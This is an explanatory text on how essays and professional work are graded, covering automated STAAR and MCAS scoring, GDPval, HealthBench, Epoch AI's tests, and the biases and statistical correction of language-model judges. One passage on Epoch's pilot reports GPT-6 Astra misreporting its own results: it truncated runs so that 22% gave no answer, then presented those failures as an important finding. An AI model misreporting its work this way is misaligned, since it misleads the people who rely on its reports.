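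Families and school districts can pay $50 to have a person rescore a test, and the state waives the fee if the score rises. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests that year and 35% gained points. In 2024 it submitted more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven pupils went from failing to passing. The district's superintendent said two such years in a row looked like a pattern.

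The 35% can't be taken as the error rate for all tests, because the district chose which ones to submit. Suppose rescoring all 100,000 tests would raise 2,000 scores. Teachers who know their pupils well appeal 3,000 scores that look too low, including 1,050 of those 2,000, so 35% of the appeals succeed. Suppose instead that rescoring would raise 20,000 scores, but the teachers are worse at spotting them and their 3,000 appeals again include only 1,050. The success rate is still 35%, even though rescoring would raise ten times as many scores.

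Appeals also reveal only scores that are too low, because nobody has reason to appeal a score that is too high and the state doesn't lower scores on appeal. By late July 2025, schools and families statewide had appealed the scores of about 21,600 of more than three million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 had changed. That is 0.2% of all tests. Rescoring every test would change at least that share, but the appeals don't provide a useful upper limit.

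Even if the state picked tests for rescoring at random, a large share of scores would probably rise. In the 2024 random sample, machine and human scores differed on 39% to 51% of essays on each scale. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, rescoring would raise the scores of roughly a fifth to a quarter of essays on each scale. A success rate of 35% among tests selected for rescoring is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the engine and better evidence that essay scores are imprecise. That imprecision matters a great deal to a pupil one point below a pass. The high school's principal doubted that many of its families, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on an appeal.

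The third-grade results are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. About 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas gained points, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by four or more points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded. In the 2024 sample, machine and human scores differed by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays on each scale. Dallas may have been very good at choosing which tests to submit, but the automatic zeros, most common in third grade in 2024, also deserve checking.

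The Texas Education Agency replied that districts appeal scores they expect to change, that people had given some of the appealed scores, and that differences come from "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". The first point is correct. The agency could test the last one by comparing how often appeals succeed for machine-scored and human-scored essays. To estimate how often scores would change overall, it could have people rescore a random sample of tests without knowing the first score, and let scores go down as well as up. This would need little extra work, because people already score at least 25% of responses, including the random check.

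### The 2025 court ruling

Five districts sued the state's education commissioner in August 2024 to stop the release of that year's school grades, and 28 more joined later. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District's *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued, among other things, that the commissioner had introduced computer scoring without ensuring that the results stayed valid and reliable. A trial judge blocked the release.

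The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision on 3 July 2025 and dismissed the case. Texas officials are immune from such suits unless they act outside their legal authority. State law requires expert review of the tests, which the commissioner had obtained, but it doesn't require hand scoring. Members of the state's expert committee testified in support of the engine. One of them, the Harvard professor Andrew Ho, said the engine does better than a second human reader would. The districts called no testing experts, only school officials who found some of the results suspicious.

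The court therefore ruled that the districts had no valid claim against the commissioner, but it did not find that the engine scores accurately. A partly dissenting judge would have let the districts seek more data before the court ruled. Like the plaintiffs who wanted LinkedIn's error rates, the districts needed information that the other side held.

The court also discounted the successful appeals, because rescoring can show that a machine and a person disagree but not which of them is right. That is true of a single essay, but Texas trains the engine to reproduce human scores and uses the human score whenever there is one. By the state's own standard, the engine would be scoring too low if people consistently gave a random sample of essays higher scores than it did. The court considered the 2024 tests and ruled before The Dallas Morning News published the 2025 third-grade figures.

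### An unmistakable fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had a different kind of failure in 2025, when about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, spread over 145 districts, got wrong scores because of what the state called a temporary technical issue, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July while looking at preliminary results. Two essays seemed to be off by one and two points, which might have been ordinary disagreement, but the machine had given zero to a third essay that the teacher gave six points out of seven. The state's contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, and the article reports that the problem was resolved in early August.

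In Massachusetts, a machine gives essays in grades 3 to 8 their first score, and trained people check 10% of the essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025). In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score.

A 10% check of all 750,000 essays would have covered 75,000, including about 140 of the faulty ones. Average agreement would have barely changed. If the weighted kappa was otherwise 0.80, and scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, 140 errors of six points each would lower it only to 0.79. The scoring system could still meet every acceptance rule used in Texas. Requiring someone to investigate each gap of four or more points would be much more likely to catch such a fault, and it would use scores the state was already collecting.

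## Grading professional work done by language models

Language models now produce professional work in large quantities, so their developers need some way to grade it. Texas could hire thousands of temporary workers to score essays, but far fewer people can judge a lawyer's memo or an engineer's drawing, and their time is expensive. Professional work also has many acceptable versions, as translations do, and experts disagree about which is better.

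### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

In OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts choose between a model's work and a professional's. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, along with the necessary files and a finished product. Typical tasks are forecasting revenue for a retailer and redesigning a factory floor to shorten walking distances. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

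The published results cover 220 of these tasks. An expert in the same occupation reads the request, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Nobody has to define a correct answer beforehand, and an unexpected approach can rank first. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

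This kind of grading is slow. Each model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues count two graders as agreeing fully if they prefer the same work, and as half agreeing if one of them calls a tie. On this measure the experts agreed 71% of the time, which is only moderately better than chance. Two graders who picked the model at random, as often as it wins, would agree about half the time on a model that wins half its comparisons. They would agree 78% of the time on a model that wins one in eight, as GPT-4o did, because both would usually pick the professional.

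Disagreement between individual graders matters less for an average over 1,980 comparisons. In autumn 2025, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and developers have released several generations of models since.

A score of 50% would mean parity with these professionals on these tasks, which are unusually well explained. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving it to work out where to find data and what the result should look like. Presentation also affects the score. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its formatting, together with some changes to the software around it, noticeably improved its results, and the prompt alone raised its win rate by 5 points.

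A model that loses a comparison may still have produced something useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, about 3% of the time, and unfit for use another 26% of the time. In roughly half of the ratings, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version, contradicting the original grader.

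### When checking the work costs more than doing it

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but somebody has to check the result. Checking took an expert 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. Suppose a professional tries the model once, checks its work, and starts again from scratch if it isn't good enough. If *w* is the share of attempts that are good enough, the average time is

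time = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

The model takes only a few minutes, so this arrangement saves time only if the success rate *w* is above about 109/404, or 27%. The professional works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5, which succeeds 39% of the time, as without it, but would be slowed down by GPT-4o, which succeeds 12.5% of the time.

The calculation underestimates the model's usefulness in that people can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it also overestimates it by assuming that the checker notices every fault, and it leaves out the harm done by faults that get through, which could be far worse than the loss of a few hours' work.

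Language models score lower on freelance projects than on GDPval. The Remote Labor Index covers work such as architecture, animation and web applications, and human evaluators compare each result with one that a client paid a professional to make. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Fable 5 is much newer than Opus 4.1, so its lower score must come from harder projects or stricter judging.

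### Criteria written for each conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI also published in 2025, grades replies against written criteria instead of comparing them with a professional's answer. Arora, Wei and colleagues built it from 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging the reply to each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

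Suppose a person writes that they have sudden chest pain. Physicians might give a reply 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 6 for telling them not to drive and 4 for using plain language, and take away 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A plainly worded reply that tells the person to call an ambulance but also recommends a drug without asking about allergies, and doesn't mention driving, earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30%.

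Any reply that meets the criteria earns the points, however it is worded. The criteria also divide one hard judgement into several easier ones. GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Experts therefore do most of their work once, when they write the criteria, while GDPval needs new expert comparisons for every model.

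A score depends on which criteria the physicians thought to write down, so a reply gets no credit for a good point they didn't anticipate. A long reply also has more chances to meet the criteria than a short one. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored well below the leading models. This is weak evidence that the models give better medical advice, because the physicians' replies were shorter and doctors don't normally write long chat messages.

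When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. Like GDPval's first results, these scores are now mainly useful as a baseline. A reply could earn most of its points and still contain harmful advice, so a score of 60% does not mean that three in five replies were safe to use.

### One organisation's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff grade the output against a list of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

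*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The 17-point gap is surprising because the two leaders roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had set the index's record of 174 earlier that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Most benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can check, and two models can be equally good at those and still differ in how well they choose what to put in a chart.

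A model can meet 82% of requirements on average without finishing a single task. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each with an independent probability of 82%, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time. To meet them all half the time, it would need a probability of nearly 97% for each. Real failures cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why partial credit is a poor guide to whether people can stop checking the model's work.

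The requirements that models miss may also be the difficult ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in the October round. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A report like that could be well organised and clearly written even though its main conclusion is wrong.

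Epoch's test is good evidence about a decision Epoch has to make, because the graders know what the work is for and would have to deal with any mistakes. But 11 tasks at one research group can't represent office work in general, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch considers cluttered.

The choice of tasks also affects the headline result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the models' failure on all the rest is less surprising. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it. Some employees' first drafts would presumably need revision too, so it would help to mix employees' drafts with the models' work and grade everything blind, as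 GDPval tried to do.

### Model judges and their biases

Expert grading is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges, which can grade thousands of answers overnight. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges that score one piece of work, compare two, or rank several. The developer gives the judge the work, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and the judge returns a grade, often with an explanation.

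GDPval has an automated judge based on GPT-5. It agreed with individual experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It can't use the internet or run most programming languages, and it has trouble with sounds other than speech, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for it. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

More seriously, this judge agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is probably because language models rate their own text higher, as researchers have repeatedly found. Hong saw the same tendency at Epoch, where models rated their own output above better work by people. A judge with this bias can change which company's model appears to be ahead.

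Judges can also favour whichever answer they read first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Evaluators can run every comparison twice and count a contradiction as a tie, which removes the advantage of position but doubles the number of judgements. Zheng and colleagues also found that some judges rewarded answers padded with repeated points, a bias that swapping the order does not correct.

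Newer judges may make these mistakes less often, but a developer can't assume so. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) lists further complaints, including that small changes to a judge's instructions can change its grades and that its success may come from having memorised the test. Before relying on a judge, someone has to compare its grades with people's, and that comparison has its own problems.

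### How pooled ratings flatter a judge

Researchers usually collect several human ratings for each item, pool them by taking the median or average, and measure how well the judge agrees with the pooled rating. They then compare this with how well people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison favours the judge, because a pooled rating contains less random error than one person's and is therefore easier to agree with.

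The fair comparison holds out one person at a time and measures how well that person agrees with the pooled rating of the others. He and colleagues did this for three existing sets of ratings of programmers' work. In the table, "commit messages" are programmers' notes describing a change to a program. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, and nine students rated the readability of code. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for several raters and takes into account how close their grades are.

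| | People with one another | Judge with pooled rating | One person with the others' pooled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, disputed | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

By the usual comparison, the judge scores higher than people in all three rows. It scores lower than the held-out person in two of them, and its small lead on disputed messages is not statistically significant. The readability gap isn't significant either, because that collection has only 124 items. Over all items, the judges that the original studies had found best scored below the held-out person on every quality tested.

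Looking only at disputed items is also misleading, because it can make a judge look more reliable than the human raters. Suppose three people rate a summary of some code 1, 3 and 5. If a researcher selects the summary because the ratings differ, poor agreement among the raters is guaranteed. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the median exactly, but so would many people who weren't on the panel.

As a control, He et al. put a person in the judge's place. They selected code summaries on which two raters disagreed, then scored a third rater against those two. The third rater appeared to beat the others by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same test was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so its apparent superiority on disputed summaries is not evidence that it judges better than people. Reporting results separately by level of agreement, as Elangovan et al. advise, is still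 useful, but the disputed group needs a control like this one.

Stronger models did not consistently close the gap. On commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. The three newer models used instructions that earlier researchers had chosen because they worked well with older models, which may have lowered the newer models' scores. Two systems that combine several judgements did about as well as a held-out person on readability, but not on most other qualities.

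A model that agrees less well with nine students is a worse substitute for another student, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at recognising readable code. High agreement doesn't prove that a model is good at a task, either. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) found that expert ratings of classroom teaching were very unreliable, and that one family of models looked "super-human" by standard measures. Methods that allowed for the unreliable ratings revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models and the human raters.

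### Questions with more than one reasonable rating

Sometimes a rater would accept two different ratings of the same answer because the criteria can be read in two ways. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing raters to choose one rating makes validation of LLM judges misleading, because people and models may settle the ambiguity differently even when they agree on which ratings are reasonable.

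Suppose a test has 100 answers. Only one rating is reasonable for 50 of them. For the other 50, "pass" and "fail" are both reasonable, but people choose "pass" when they have to pick one.

| | Matches on clear answers | Rating of ambiguous answers | Agreement with people's forced choice | Share of reasonable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 of 50 | Fail | 50% | 100% |
| Judge B | 40 of 50 | Pass | 90% | 90% |

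The usual validation method selects judge B, although judge A never gives an unreasonable rating. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by theirs.

The method doesn't make judge A suitable for every purpose. If a company uses the ratings to decide which answers to block, failing all 50 ambiguous answers means blocking them all. The company then has to decide how its criteria apply to those cases and tell both the raters and the judge.

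### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

De Wynter proposes a way to test a judge without human grades. The judge must produce an example similar to the item it labelled, and a checker tests at random whether the example satisfies the same written criteria. De Wynter proves that a judge that hasn't learned the labelling rule passes *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% for three rounds. The test works for yes-or-no labels that follow from explicit criteria. It can't establish whether a marketing plan is persuasive, so people still have to do some grading for most professional work.

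They don't have to grade everything. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model grades with a few human ones. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People also grade a random 400 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those 400, the judge passes 82% and the people pass 74%, so the judge is 8 points too generous. Subtracting that from its overall figure gives

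80% + (74% − 82%) = 72%

The 400 human grades alone would give 74%. The corrected figure is lower because the judge passed a slightly higher share of the 400 than of the whole collection, which suggests the sample happened to contain somewhat better answers.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual answers. Suppose they disagree on 48 of the 400, with the judge too generous on 40 and too strict on 8. The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±3.4 points, compared with ±4.3 for the human grades alone. If they disagree on 112, with the judge too generous on 72 and too strict on 40, its average error is still 8 points, but the margin grows to ±5.2, which is worse than using the human grades alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable.

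The correction works even for a badly biased judge, but the 400 answers must be a random sample of the 10,000. If people graded only the answers the judge was unsure about, its error on those answers would be a poor estimate of its error on the rest. Like Goldberg's correction, this one treats the human grades as right, so the 72% includes any bias the graders share.

Each model under test needs its own human grades because the judge's error can differ between models. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the answers from a model made by the judge's own company and 78% of the answers from another model, but these rates are 8 and 2 points too high, respectively. The corrected scores are 72% and 76%, which reverses the ranking. Subtracting 8 points from both would have left the first model ahead.

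### The limit on savings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge model is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human grades needed for a given precision by more than half. This holds even with unlimited grades from the judge.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human grades. With unlimited model grades,

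human grades needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × human grades needed without it

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy fails all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones, so half of its 200 "fail" verdicts are false alarms. Its ρ² is 0.44, so an evaluator who needed 400 human grades without the judge would need about 222 with it.

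Other judges with the same accuracy do worse. If the judge passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 good ones, ρ² is about 0.20 and the evaluator needs about 321 human grades. A judge that passes every answer is also right 900 times out of 1,000, but it saves no human grades. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible saving approaches one half but never exceeds it. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments.

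The limit matters most to a developer testing its newest and strongest model, since it may have no better model to use as the judge. It rests on several assumptions. Each answer has to be simply right or wrong by the human standard, and the evaluator wants only the overall share of right answers. The judge's verdicts also have to point in the right direction. (A judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative, since the evaluator could reverse its verdicts.)

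The assumption about accuracy is the most likely to fail, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A judge that has the physicians' criteria, or that can run a program to see whether it works, may be right more often than the model it grades. If the judge were wrong on only 20 of the 1,000 answers, 10 in each direction, ρ² would be 0.79 and the evaluator would need about 84 human grades instead of 400.

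A judge that saves an expert few grades when estimating a score can still be very good at finding mistakes. In the best case above, an expert who read only the 200 answers that the judge failed would find all 100 wrong ones. An expert reading in random order would have to read nearly the whole collection to find them all. But the 200 failed answers can't show whether the judge missed any mistakes, so the expert would also have to read a random sample of the answers it passed, as lawyers do with their reject pile.
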